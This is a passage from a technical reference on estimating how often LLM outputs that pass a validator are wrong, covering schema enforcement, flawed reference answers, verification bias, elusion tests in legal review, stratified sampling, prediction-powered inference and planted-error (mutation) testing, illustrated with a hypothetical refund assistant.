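The tax measured on answers was 20.0 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 11.9 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B. The third model, SmolLM2 1.7B, became more accurate, but the formula records a gain as zero, so an average of these taxes would leave out any gains.

The calendar test is cleaner because every output was valid in both modes. Qwen2.5 1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries, getting 91.5% right when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.0% when the decoder enforced the schema. For one request, a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the schema-enforced output had the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes.

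All 104 failures under enforcement had the wrong duration, and in 102 of them it was the only error. Because the errors are so concentrated in one field, the drop may reflect a quirk of this model and decoder more than a general effect of schemas.

The schema required the duration to be a whole number of at least 1. An upper limit of 120 minutes would have rejected Leo's meeting, but it would also reject real three-hour meetings. A rule that compares the duration with the number of minutes in the request would avoid those false alarms, as long as requests state the length in minutes.

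Even in the largest model tested, Qwen2.5 3B, answer accuracy fell from 39.0% to 23.7% under enforcement, and the wrong-but-valid share rose from 43.6% to 75.2%.

Part of the problem may be that an answer-only schema leaves the model no space to work through a question. In a smaller experiment, Ray let four models solve each question first and then put the answer into the schema. This gave 40.7% usable correct answers, compared with 26.8% for the answer-only schema and 36.5% for a schema with an extra field for reasoning.

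### Larger models

Ray's results stop at 3 billion parameters, and tests on larger models have had mixed results. Geng and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on three reasoning tasks, using a schema that included a reasoning field. Accuracy stayed level or rose by up to about four points with every decoder. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports that enforcing the schema produced more exact matches for every model tested on 100 tasks with a known correct JSON object.

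*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models with up to 70 billion parameters on extracting data from 995 emails. Enforcing the schema as well as including it in the prompt reduced outright failures from 1,597 to 18, and missing fields or values from 2,879 to 1,169. But wrong values and extra fields rose from 14,171 to 20,652, and the number of completely correct outputs hardly changed, from 7,791 to 7,646. GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024 included for comparison, returned 473 flawed outputs without enforcement and 555 with it.

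*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models from late 2025 on 35 long or complicated PDF documents. Valid outputs fell from 51% to 37% of 210 attempts (107 to 77) when the providers enforced the schema themselves, mainly because all three providers refused the résumé schema, which had produced 26 valid outputs when it was only in the prompt. Where the providers accepted a schema, accuracy fell for some models and rose for others.

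*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) found that enforcement helped weaker models, but the first-try accuracy of Hermes 4 405B fell sharply. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) found only small changes when three commercial models extracted values from 115 meeting transcripts.

| Source | Model | What the test scores | Not enforced | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
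| Geng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Maths word problems | 80.1% | 81.6–83.8% |
| *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* | Hermes 4 405B | JSON objects, first try | 92.5% | 35.0% |
| Ferguson and colleagues | GPT-5 | Fields in credit agreements | 86.9% | 70.0% |
| Ferguson and colleagues | GPT-5 | Fields in research papers | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| Ferguson and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | Fields in credit agreements | 84.6% | 88.5% |
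| Singh and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Values in meeting transcripts | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Singh and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Values in meeting transcripts | 23.7% | 27.0% |

Without enforcement, none of GPT-5's outputs for research papers were valid, so its gain there starts from a score of zero. The Hermes result is hard to interpret, and a fault in the software that ran the model could produce a drop of that size. There is no good evidence that enforcement generally makes large models less accurate. It might still do so for a particular model and schema, so a team would need to run its own inputs with and without enforcement.

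### How often the values are wrong

The Structured Output Benchmark gives a broader estimate of how many values are wrong in valid objects. Singh and colleagues gave 21 models 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, each with a schema for the answer. They turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where the provider allowed it. Their main score is the share of values that exactly match the reference answer.

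In the paper's detailed results, between 17% and 25% of values were wrong for the 16 models whose outputs satisfied the schema more than 97% of the time. The paper reports a range of 17% to 31% for these models, but the 31% belongs to GPT-OSS 20B, which satisfied the schema only 86% of the time, and the benchmark counts every value in an invalid output as wrong.

Practically all of GPT-5.4's outputs were valid, and 82.5% of its values were correct. But a single wrong value prevents an output from matching the reference completely, and only 48.6% of outputs did. About 51% were therefore valid but wrong.

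Some of those mismatches are harmless. Exact matching rejects "United States" where the reference has "American", and it counts a correct list as wrong if the order differs. One sample schema requires a written explanation, which two correct answers would rarely phrase identically. Other mismatches are real errors. In one meeting, the team gave the target market as people aged 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35".

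Accuracy was lower on harder material, although the models received everything as text. The best model got 67.2% of values right on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. A model from the researchers' own company came sixth overall on the leaderboard.

### A prototype with empty sections

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that summarised shift logs for the next crew and for a compliance dashboard. All its outputs were valid JSON, but none had content in every required section. The engineers found this by checking that each section existed, lists had at least one entry, and values were not null. JSON Schema can express all of these rules, so a full schema would have caught the errors.

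The engineers then went through the output field by field and found that more than half of the fields, such as timestamps and severity levels, already existed in the log. In the new version, code copies those fields and the model makes only the remaining judgements, such as how to classify an event.

This raised compliance from 0% to 47%. Every remaining failure involved a log in which the operator had recorded no system conditions, so there was nothing to put in some sections. The engineers made the code add an entry stating what it had examined and that it had found nothing, and compliance rose to 73% and then 100%. The test used 15 synthetic logs and showed that the sections had content, but not that the model's classifications were correct.

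Having code copy a field prevents the model from getting that field wrong, but it can also remove evidence of another mistake. If the refund shop's code filled in the amount from the order record, the mix-up between the lamp and the fan would produce a refund of $71, and the rule that the amount must equal the price paid would no longer catch the mix-up.

### Errors in the reference answers

Each of these figures depends on the reference answers, which can also be wrong. Goh and Mueller of Cleanlab, which sells error detection for LLM outputs, found substantial errors in every public data-extraction dataset they examined. They give examples but no error rates.

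Some of the reference answers are wrong. One text asks a student to reply before an examination on 18/01/1960, and the reference lists the examination date as a date of birth. Another reference gives "five years" as the end date of a lease that runs for five years from November 2012. Other reference answers are inconsistent, as in a dataset of financial terms that marks "assets" in a sentence about one company's purchase but not in a very similar sentence about another's.

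A wrong reference can raise or lower the number of misses counted. If the model correctly returns no date of birth for the student but the reference lists one, the output counts as wrong, and accepting it counts as a miss when it shouldn't. If the model makes the same mistake as the reference, a real miss counts as a correct acceptance.

Wrong reference values have a larger effect when a team scores whole documents. In Goh and Mueller's corrected dataset of personal information, which has 56 fields per document, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right but got every field right in only 46% of documents. If 1% of the reference values in such a dataset were wrong, and the errors were spread at random, about 43% of the documents would contain at least one error.

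Singh and colleagues checked their references by reviewing five random samples of 100 text records each. They estimated that about 3% of records still had errors after people and a model had reviewed the data. Errors at that rate could not explain why GPT-5.4 failed to match half of the references, but they could easily change the order of the top three models, which are within half a percentage point of each other.

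The easiest way to find bad references is to check the cases where a strong model disagrees with them. This finds correct outputs that were scored as wrong, but not cases where the model and the reference make the same mistake. Correcting only the disagreements therefore raises the model's measured accuracy while the shared mistakes still count as correct. To find those, a reviewer also has to check some of the answers on which the model and the reference agree.

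## Estimating misses from a sample of passed outputs

A live system has no reference answers, so people have to read its outputs and decide which are wrong. A random sample can represent all the outputs, as long as it includes some the validator accepted.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The procedure has five steps:

1. Define the population, such as all final outputs from one month under the same model, prompt and validator. The system has to log the rejected outputs too, along with the data that the validator read at the time.
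2. Draw one random sample from the accepted outputs and another from the rejected ones.
3. Mix the two samples, hide the validator's verdicts, and have reviewers label each output as correct, wrong or ambiguous.
4. Multiply the share of wrong outputs in each sample by the size of the group it came from.
5. Report the results with an interval that reflects the number of labels.

Passed and rejected outputs need separate samples because rejections are usually rare. If a validator rejects 400 of 10,000 outputs, a single random sample of 600 would contain only about 24 rejected ones.

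Hiding the validator's verdicts stops reviewers from simply agreeing with them. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021), an essay on document searches in lawsuits, compares reviewers who know the earlier verdict to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from questioners who knew the answer. The essay argues that if reviewers know or can guess the verdict, nobody can put a limit on the error in the estimate. Other details may also influence reviewers. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) audited a language model's labels on job advertisements and found inconclusive signs that seeing the salary changed a reader's judgement of whether a job was remote.

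Even careful reviewers disagree. According to Grossman and Cormack, a second expert will find only about 65% of the documents that a first expert judged relevant to a case. Refunds are probably easier to judge, but small labelling errors matter more when misses are rare. If reviewers mark 1% of correct outputs as wrong, they will record about four false misses in a sample of 400 accepted outputs.

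A second reviewer can reread every apparent miss to catch correct outputs that the first reviewer marked as wrong. But this can only lower the count of misses, so the second reviewer should also reread some of the outputs that the first one marked as correct.

### The refund estimate

Suppose the shop follows this procedure for 10,000 refund outputs and labels 600 of them.

| | Outputs | Labelled | Wrong in sample | Estimated wrong in total |
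|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 400 | 200 | 150 (75%) | 300 caught |
| Accepted | 9,600 | 400 | 12 (3%) | 288 missed |

Coverage is 300 / (300 + 288), or about 51%, and the pass-through error rate is 3%. The other 100 rejections are false alarms, so the false-alarm rate is 1.1%.

Only 12 of the labelled outputs are misses, so chance has a large effect on the result. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty for a proportion. If *p* is the share of wrong outputs in a sample of *n*, its limits are

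(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 12 out of 400 the limits are 1.7% and 5.2%, or between 166 and 496 misses. With the number of caught errors fixed at 300, coverage is between 38% and 64%.

The rejected sample adds little to this uncertainty. Its Wilson interval for the number of caught errors runs from 274 to 322, which would move coverage only between 49% and 53% if misses stayed at 288. The shop should therefore use any extra labels on accepted outputs. If it labelled 1,600 of them and found 48 wrong, the interval for coverage would narrow to between 44% and 58%.

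Grossman and Cormack warn that people often misread margins of error here. A sample of about 2,400 documents gives a margin of at most 2 points for a simple proportion, but the margin for recall (their term for coverage) can be several times larger. In the refund example, the margin is about 1.7 points for the pass-through error rate and 13 points for coverage.

Ambiguous outputs can change the estimate just as much. If reviewers couldn't decide on another five of the 400 accepted outputs, counting those five as wrong would lower coverage from 51% to 42%. Reporting both figures shows how much the estimate depends on the ambiguous outputs.

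### Verification bias

Many teams review only the outputs the validator rejects, which makes coverage look like 100%. If the refund shop labelled both rejected and passed outputs but pooled the labels without weighting them, coverage would still look like 93% (150 out of 162).

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy only if a screening test is abnormal, so they rarely learn about the cancers the test missed. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients.

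| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Weighting each group by its size lowers the estimate to 67 of 117, or 57%. It also corrects the false-alarm rate from 42% to 9%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same pattern, in which verifying only positive results makes a test look better at finding disease and worse at clearing healthy people.

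The refund estimate uses this same weighting. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* credits it to Begg and Greenes, and notes that if only the test result decides who gets verified, the share of normal results that are wrong is already unbiased and needs no correction. Similarly, the shop can estimate its pass-through error rate from accepted outputs alone.

This no longer works if something else influences which outputs people check. If the shop reviews accepted refunds only when a customer complains, it will overlook the mix-up between the lamp and the fan, because that customer got the money she expected.

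Checking only the outputs a model flags can be misleading. A small language model labelled Farahat's 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not. It wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs as remote, so a review of the jobs it labelled remote would have found few mistakes, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. It tended to catch short advertisements that mentioned remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once.

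Weighting removes the bias but leaves the effect of chance. In Cronin and Vickers' example, the corrected detection rate depends heavily on how many cancers turn up among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans:

| Cancers found among the 40 | Corrected detection rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

The same thing happens in published research. One study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected detection rate of 100%, with no missed cases among the women who had the follow-up examination. Cronin and Vickers calculated that a single missed case would have lowered the rate to 70%. The rate in a heart-disease study with 32 missed cases was much more stable. It was 65%, and 25 or 40 missed cases instead would have changed it by only three points.

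The precision of the estimate depends more on the number of misses found than on the number of outputs labelled. The relative error in the estimated number of misses is roughly 1/√*k*, where *k* is the number found in the sample. That is about 29% for 12 misses and 10% for 100.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have a similar problem in lawsuits, where each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails and hand over the relevant ones. The documents that the search doesn't select are called the null set. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the null set to estimate how many relevant documents it contains.

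The null set corresponds to the accepted outputs, and a relevant document left in it corresponds to a faulty output that the validator missed. The elusion rate is therefore the pass-through error rate.

Favro examined one of these tests in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a 2023 court order in a patent case. A company had read 2,397 documents from its null set and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. But the null set had grown to 662,502 documents, so Favro estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained. The company's latest round of searching had produced only 54. The Wilson interval runs from about 150 to 2,000 missed documents.

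The other side then proposed a new search term, which found 28 relevant documents. Favro saw their absence from the sample as a reason to doubt the test. However, a random sample of that size had about a 90% chance of containing none of the 28, and the sample had already indicated that hundreds of documents were missed. A targeted search is good for finding particular misses, but it can't estimate how many there are.

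The sample size was a convention. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on 2,399 documents, which guarantees a 2-point margin of error at 95% confidence. A margin that wide is little help in estimating a rate of 0.08%.

An elusion test on its own also assumes that the rest of the documents have the right labels. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by Douglas Forrest of the legal services company ILS, illustrates the problem with an invented collection of five million documents:

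| | Marked relevant | Marked irrelevant | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

If the lawyers sample only the unread documents, they divide 250,000 by 330,000 and report recall of 76%. Sampling all three groups gives 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. Reviewers had read most of the missed documents and wrongly marked them as irrelevant.

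The refund shop would make a smaller version of this mistake if it assumed that every rejection was right, because it would then calculate coverage as 400 out of 688, or 58% instead of 51%. If employees review rejected refunds and release some, the released refunds form a third group and need their own sample.

Real document reviews have similar gaps. In *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024) had barristers use two competing tools to search 169,000 documents from an Irish lawsuit. For one of the tools, they estimated recall with both the elusion test its vendor recommended and a blind review of samples from all the groups. The elusion test gave "inconsistent and improbably high" estimates. In the widest gap that ACEDS lists, recall was 91% by the elusion test and 55% by the blind review. Two of the researchers, Grossman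 and Cormack, had developed the rival tool.

A 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave also found a 36-point gap. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes how a team of 24 people used search software to review 45,004 documents from a public archive on opioids. An elusion test put recall at 100%, while an expert's blind review of a random sample from the whole collection put it at 64%. None of the relevant documents in the sample came from the software's discards, but the reviewers had wrongly rejected many that the software had shown them.

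### When the sample contains no errors

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't mean that the remaining outputs have none. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of finding no errors in 300 outputs is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when *r* is about 1%, so a rate of up to about 1% remains plausible. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/*n*, where *n* is the sample size. The Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper limit of 1.3%, because it is two-sided and allows 2.5% for chance at each end instead of 5% at one end.

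For the refund shop, an error rate of 1% would mean 96 misses among 9,600 accepted outputs. If the validator had caught 300 errors, coverage would still be at least 76%.

The same result gives very little information about a system that makes few errors. The first hypothetical validator in this reference caught 20 of 100 errors and passed 9,881 outputs, 80 of which were wrong. A random sample of 300 passed outputs has about an 8% chance of containing none of those 80. If it contained none, the upper limit would be about 99 misses, so coverage could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

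A small error rate can also mean many errors when the number of outputs is large. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026) used a model to extract 5.5 million facts about plants and animals. One filter checked each value against a schema, and another required a supporting quote that appeared word for word in the source text.

Wang then checked 100 accepted records outside the most sensitive categories, and the quote supported the value in all of them. The lower Wilson limit is 96.3%, so if the 100 records are treated as a random sample, up to about 187,000 of 5.1 million records could be unsupported. In sensitive categories such as toxicity, all 50 sampled records passed, so up to about 31,000 of 429,000 could be bad.

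A cheaper check of all 5.4 million stored records with a quote found a problem that these samples hadn't revealed. About 536,000 quotes did not exactly match the source text, so the filter should have rejected them. A team can rerun its existing rules on all its stored records before paying for labels.

### Stratified sampling

A stratified sample divides the accepted outputs into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. If *W* is a stratum's share of all accepted outputs, *p* its error rate in the sample and *n* its number of labels, then

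estimated error rate = sum of *Wp* over all strata

variance of the estimate ≈ sum of *W*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over all strata

The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.

The strata can be based on an inaccurate predictor of errors. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped answers by the model's reported confidence, even though most models were overconfident. Random sampling within each group keeps the estimate unbiased, and the estimate becomes more precise if the groups have different error rates.

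For refunds, a natural way to divide the outputs is by the number of recent orders, since the model can't confuse two orders if there is only one. These invented figures add up to the same 288 misses:

| Customer has | Accepted outputs | Misses | Error rate | Labels out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recent order | 8,400 | 84 | 1% | 260 |
| Several recent orders | 1,200 | 204 | 17% | 140 |

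The last column uses Neyman allocation, which minimises the variance by allocating labels to each stratum in proportion to *W*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). This reduces the standard error of the estimated number of misses from 82 to 64. A simple random sample would need about 650 labels to match that precision.

The shop wouldn't know these error rates in advance, so it would have to estimate them from a small pilot sample. Allocating the labels poorly can make the final estimate worse. Choi and colleagues estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test with 200 labels. The typical error was 4.6 points when each confidence group got the same number of labels, and 2.5 when larger groups got proportionally more. The best possible allocation reduced it to 2.4.

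Stratification helps less when the misses are spread thinly through a large stratum. Each label then represents many outputs, up to 300 in Farahat's audit. If the shop found no misses among its 260 labels for customers with one order, that group could still contain about 97 misses.

### The PowerCodeBench audit

*Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (Wu, Wang and Fan, 2026) includes a stratified audit of accepted outputs. Its benchmark, PowerCodeBench, has 2,000 tasks in which a model writes a program that simulates an electricity grid and reports one value, such as the lowest voltage after a line fails.

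A fixed rule accepts the program if it runs and its answer matches a reference value, usually to within about 1%. This rule only works as a benchmark checker, because a live system wouldn't have the reference value. But much like a deployed validator, it can miss errors because a program can get the right number from the wrong analysis. For example, one program was supposed to run a simplified "DC" calculation but requested it with an option that the simulation library ignores, so the library ran the full "AC" calculation instead. The result can still be close enough to pass.

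The audit covered 610 accepted programs. Of these, 400 came from open models using the paper's full method, which supplies documentation and repairs errors. Another 60 came from commercial models using the same method, and 150 from open models using a simpler repair method. Wu and colleagues stratified the samples by model size and type of task.

Five automatic checks then examined each program:

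- whether it used the right grid and made the requested changes
- whether it ran the right kind of calculation
- whether the results were physically plausible
- whether it read the answer from the right place
- whether the printed answer came from the simulation

These checks flagged 332 programs. Two power engineers labelled all of them independently and agreed on 313, with a kappa of 0.88. After the team settled the disagreements, 138 flagged programs counted as wrong. In a further round of challenges, 129 of these labels were upheld, seven were overturned, and the other two were attributed to an unclear task. A full review of the 278 unflagged programs found 14 more wrong ones, bringing the confirmed total to 143.

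The team excluded 38 of the 610 programs because their tasks were ambiguous. Some tasks left out a detail that affected the answer, and others had more than one legitimate reading.

| Sample | Programs counted | Wrong | Unweighted error rate | Weighted error rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, full method | 375 | 84 | 22.4% | 18.5% (15.1–22.0%) |
| Commercial models, full method | 53 | 7 | 13.2% | 12.7% (4.7–22.9%) |
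| Open models, simpler repair | 144 | 52 | 36.1% | 33.5% (25.9–41.8%) |

The weighted figures estimate the pass-through error rate for all programs the rule accepted. In the main sample, weighting lowers the rate by about 4 points, mostly because of the smallest models. They supplied 15% of the sample but only 2% of all accepted programs, and 43% of their sampled programs were wrong.

The five checks caught 129 of the 143 wrong programs, or 90%, but they also flagged 170 of the 429 correct ones. If the engineers had reviewed only flagged programs, the checks would have appeared to catch every wrong program.

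The true error rates may be somewhat higher than these estimates. The challenges applied only to programs that reviewers had marked as wrong, so they could only reduce the error count. The kappa covers only the flagged programs. Reviewers checked the flagged and unflagged programs separately and may have known which were which.

The team also reviewed 100 programs that ran but gave answers the rule rejected. Of these, 89 were wrong, 8 were correct but presented the answer badly, and 3 involved unclear tasks. This sample isn't representative of all rejected programs, so it can't be combined with the other samples to calculate the rule's coverage.

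A team can also use labeled outputs to test a stricter rule. A numerical tolerance ten times tighter would have rejected 40% of the wrong programs in the main sample and fewer than 2% of the correct ones, reducing the weighted error rate to 12.0%. The refund shop could test new rules on its 12 misses, although a rule designed around those 12 would probably do worse on new misses.

A paired sample is useful for comparing two versions of a system. Wu and colleagues took 170 cases in which the same model had passed the same task with both a simpler method and the full method. The simpler method's program was wrong in 34.1% of cases and the full method's in 12.4%. Differences in model or task can't explain this gap, because both were the same within each pair.

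### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a large number of automatic labels with a small number of human ones. For example, a model judge could read all 9,600 accepted refunds while people label 400 of them. The estimate is

error rate = judge's rate on all outputs + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labelled outputs

Suppose the judge marks 3.2% of all accepted refunds as wrong. Among the 400 labelled refunds, the judge marks 14 (3.5%) as wrong and people mark 12 (3.0%). The judge's rate is 0.5 percentage points too high in this sample, so the corrected estimate is 3.2% − 0.5% = 2.7%, or 259 misses. This correction removes the judge's average bias even if the judge is inaccurate.

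A poor judge can still make the estimate less precise. The standard error depends on how often the judge and the human reviewers disagree about individual outputs:

| Judge's verdicts on the 400 labelled refunds | Disagreements | Standard error of the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 0.85 points |
| Catches 10 of 12 misses, wrongly flags 4 correct outputs | 6 | 0.61 points |
| Catches 10 of 12 misses, wrongly flags 19 correct outputs | 21 | 1.13 points |

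Using the first judge improves the estimate almost as much as doubling the number of human labels. The second judge agrees with people on about 95% of outputs, but the shop would get a better estimate without it.

As a rough rule, this form of the method saves labels only if the judge disagrees with people on fewer outputs than people find wrong. If 3% of accepted outputs are wrong, the judge has to agree with people on more than about 97% of them. If 0.1% are wrong, it has to agree on more than 99.9%.

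The five checks in the PowerCodeBench audit would have failed this test, because their results differed from the final ruling on 184 of 572 programs, while only 143 programs were wrong. They were still useful for deciding which programs to examine first.

Newer versions of the method give the judge less weight when it is less informative. In theory, this lets even the second refund judge help a little. But the shop would have to estimate the weight from the 12 misses in its labelled sample, and Choi and colleagues cite studies in which estimating it from few labels added substantial uncertainty.

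Choi and colleagues tested a different way to use a judge, in which the human labels measure the judge's error rates. If the judge accepts a share *s* of correct answers, a share *a* of wrong ones and a share *q* of all answers, then

share of answers that are correct = (*q* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

This works badly when *s* and *a* are close together, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. On a text-based test, only six of 56 combinations of a model and a judge needed fewer human labels than a simple random sample, and none did on a test with images.

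Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as a random sample. GPT-5.5 got 80.5% of the questions right, so accepting every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

These comparisons also leave out the labeling needed to find enough wrong answers to measure *a*. If 3% of accepted refunds are wrong, the shop would have to label about 1,700 of them to find 50 misses. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would need about 10,000 labels to find ten. When errors are that rare, planting known errors takes less work as a way to learn about coverage, at least for the kinds of error the shop can think of.

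## Planting known errors in outputs

A planted error is a mistake that a tester deliberately adds to a correct output. The tester runs the validator on the altered output and records whether the validator rejects it. Because the tester already knows which outputs are wrong, nobody has to read hundreds of accepted outputs to find one miss.

### From testing programs to testing validators

The method comes from software testing. A program that passes all its tests may be correct, or the tests may be too weak to find its bugs. To measure how weak they are, testers make many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. If a test fails on a mutant, the tests have detected the change, while a mutant that passes every test points to something the tests don't check.

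Two assumptions connect these small changes to real bugs. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, assume that when competent programmers write an incorrect program, it is still "close" to a correct one. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, describe the coupling effect, in which tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. If both hold, tests that catch most small changes should also catch most real bugs.

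For a validator, the model's output takes the place of the program, and the validator's rules take the place of the tests. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect outputs that people have confirmed as correct and that the validator accepts. If the validator already rejects an output, rejecting the altered version proves nothing.
2. Change one thing in each output.
3. Confirm that the change makes the output wrong.
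4. Run the validator on the altered outputs, using the data it would have read at the time, and count the rejections.

The result is the mutation score:

mutation score = planted errors rejected / planted errors that make the output wrong

A related test changes the validator instead, for example by deleting a rule.

### Changes that leave the output correct

If a tester changes a refund reason from "Lamp arrived damaged" to "Lamp damaged on arrival", the output is still correct and the validator should accept it, so the tester has to remove that change from the count of planted errors. Software testers call such changes equivalent mutants, and no general procedure can identify them all. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, remove duplicates and programs that don't compile before calculating a score, but leave equivalent mutants in because they consider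 them rare. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, cite estimates that 5% to 20% of all mutants are equivalent.

In tests of output checkers, harmless changes can greatly affect the score. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined the official checkers of several agent benchmarks before using their verdicts as labels. Two of the benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and TB-Science 0.1, run fixed tests on the files an agent leaves behind. For each task, the team either cut the reference solution's script short or damaged its output files, for example by multiplying a number by 1.1 or removing a record. They then sorted the altered results that passed the tests into correct and wrong, by hand where the change had any effect.

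| Benchmark | Altered results | Rejected | Accepted, still correct | Accepted, wrong | Score with harmless changes | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 133 | 89 | 34 | 10 | 67% | 90% |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 146 | 100 | 41 | 5 | 68% | 95% |

The last column may still be slightly too high because the manual review covered only accepted results, so any harmless change that the tests wrongly rejected counts as a caught error.

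Assuming that every accepted change is harmless would be just as risky. Kiele and colleagues had models plant bugs in short Python functions, and 65 of the bugs from their best set-up passed even a large set of extra tests. One of the researchers reviewed these 65 by hand and found that 49 were real bugs, 9 were equivalent mutants, and 7 depended on an ambiguous task description.

### Two hundred planted errors in the refund assistant

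Suppose the refund shop tests its original validator by planting 40 errors of each of five kinds. The validator checks only the schema, the amount limit, the order-number format and the keywords in the reason. The last column gives an invented split of the model's own errors across the five kinds.

| Planted error | Example | Caught | Share of real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing field | No order number | 40 of 40 | 10% |
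| Amount over the limit | $640 instead of $64 | 40 of 40 | 10% |
| Another customer's order number | A stranger's order, in the right format | 0 of 40 | 40% |
| Plausible wrong amount | $46 instead of $64 | 0 of 40 | 30% |
| Contradictory reason | "Lamp arrived late" when it arrived broken | 4 of 40 | 10% |

The validator caught four of the contradictory reasons only because they happened to contain none of the required keywords.

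The mutation score is 84 out of 200, or 42%. To estimate coverage of real errors, the shop has to weight each kind by how often it occurs:

expected coverage = sum of (share of real errors × mutation score) over all kinds

This gives 10% + 10% + 0% + 0% + 1% = 21%, half the mutation score.

The unweighted mutation score depends on the mix of errors the shop chose to plant. Planting another 80 missing fields would raise it from 42% to 59% without any change to the validator. The score can also understate the value of a new rule. A check that the order belongs to the customer would catch all 40 planted order numbers that belong to other customers, raising the mutation score by 20 points, to 62%, and expected coverage by 40 points, to 61%.

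The shares have to come from a sample that includes accepted outputs. If the shop took them from its log of rejections, about 48% of errors would be missing fields, 48% amounts over the limit and 5% contradictory reasons. Expected coverage would then be 96%, because the log contains none of the kinds of error that the validator always misses.

The weights matter less when a checker catches every kind of error at a similar rate. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) planted 90 mistakes in copies of five research papers and had a GPT-5 system, rather than a hand-written validator, look for them. It caught 60% overall, ranging from 54% of wrong cross-references to 67% of mathematical mistakes. The mistakes it reported in 2,500 published papers had a different mix, with 54% in mathematics and only 5% in cross-references. Correcting that mix for the different catch rates and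 using it as the weights gives an expected catch rate of about 62%, close to the unweighted 60%.

Planting many errors of one kind adds little if a fixed rule treats them all alike. The shop would learn as much from three missing-field errors, one for each field, as from 40. More variety is useful for the contradictory reasons, because the verdict on those depends on the wording.

The shop also didn't plant the original mix-up between the lamp and the fan, which the ownership check accepts. If such mix-ups made up 20% of real errors and the shares of the other kinds shrank in proportion, expected coverage with the ownership check would be 49% instead of 61%.

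### Planted errors in office documents

*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to fixed checking code. Its benchmark has 210 tasks in which an agent edits spreadsheets, Word documents, slides or PDFs. Each task has its own checker, which looks for required text, tests the file's internal structure (for instance, that a total is a working formula and not a typed number) and confirms that other specified parts of the document haven't changed.

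The researchers chose 36 outputs that both a human auditor and the checker had accepted, and made five altered versions of each.

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong content | 35 of 36 |
| Damaged internal structure | 33 of 36 |
| Change to a part that should stay the same | 34 of 36 |
| Output file deleted | 36 of 36 |
| File corrupted but still with the right extension | 36 of 36 |
| Total | 174 of 180 (97%) |

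Almost any checker would catch the last two kinds. Without them, the score is 102 out of 108, or 94%. One of the six misses was arguably harmless, since the change affected only how a worksheet is displayed, which was irrelevant to the task.

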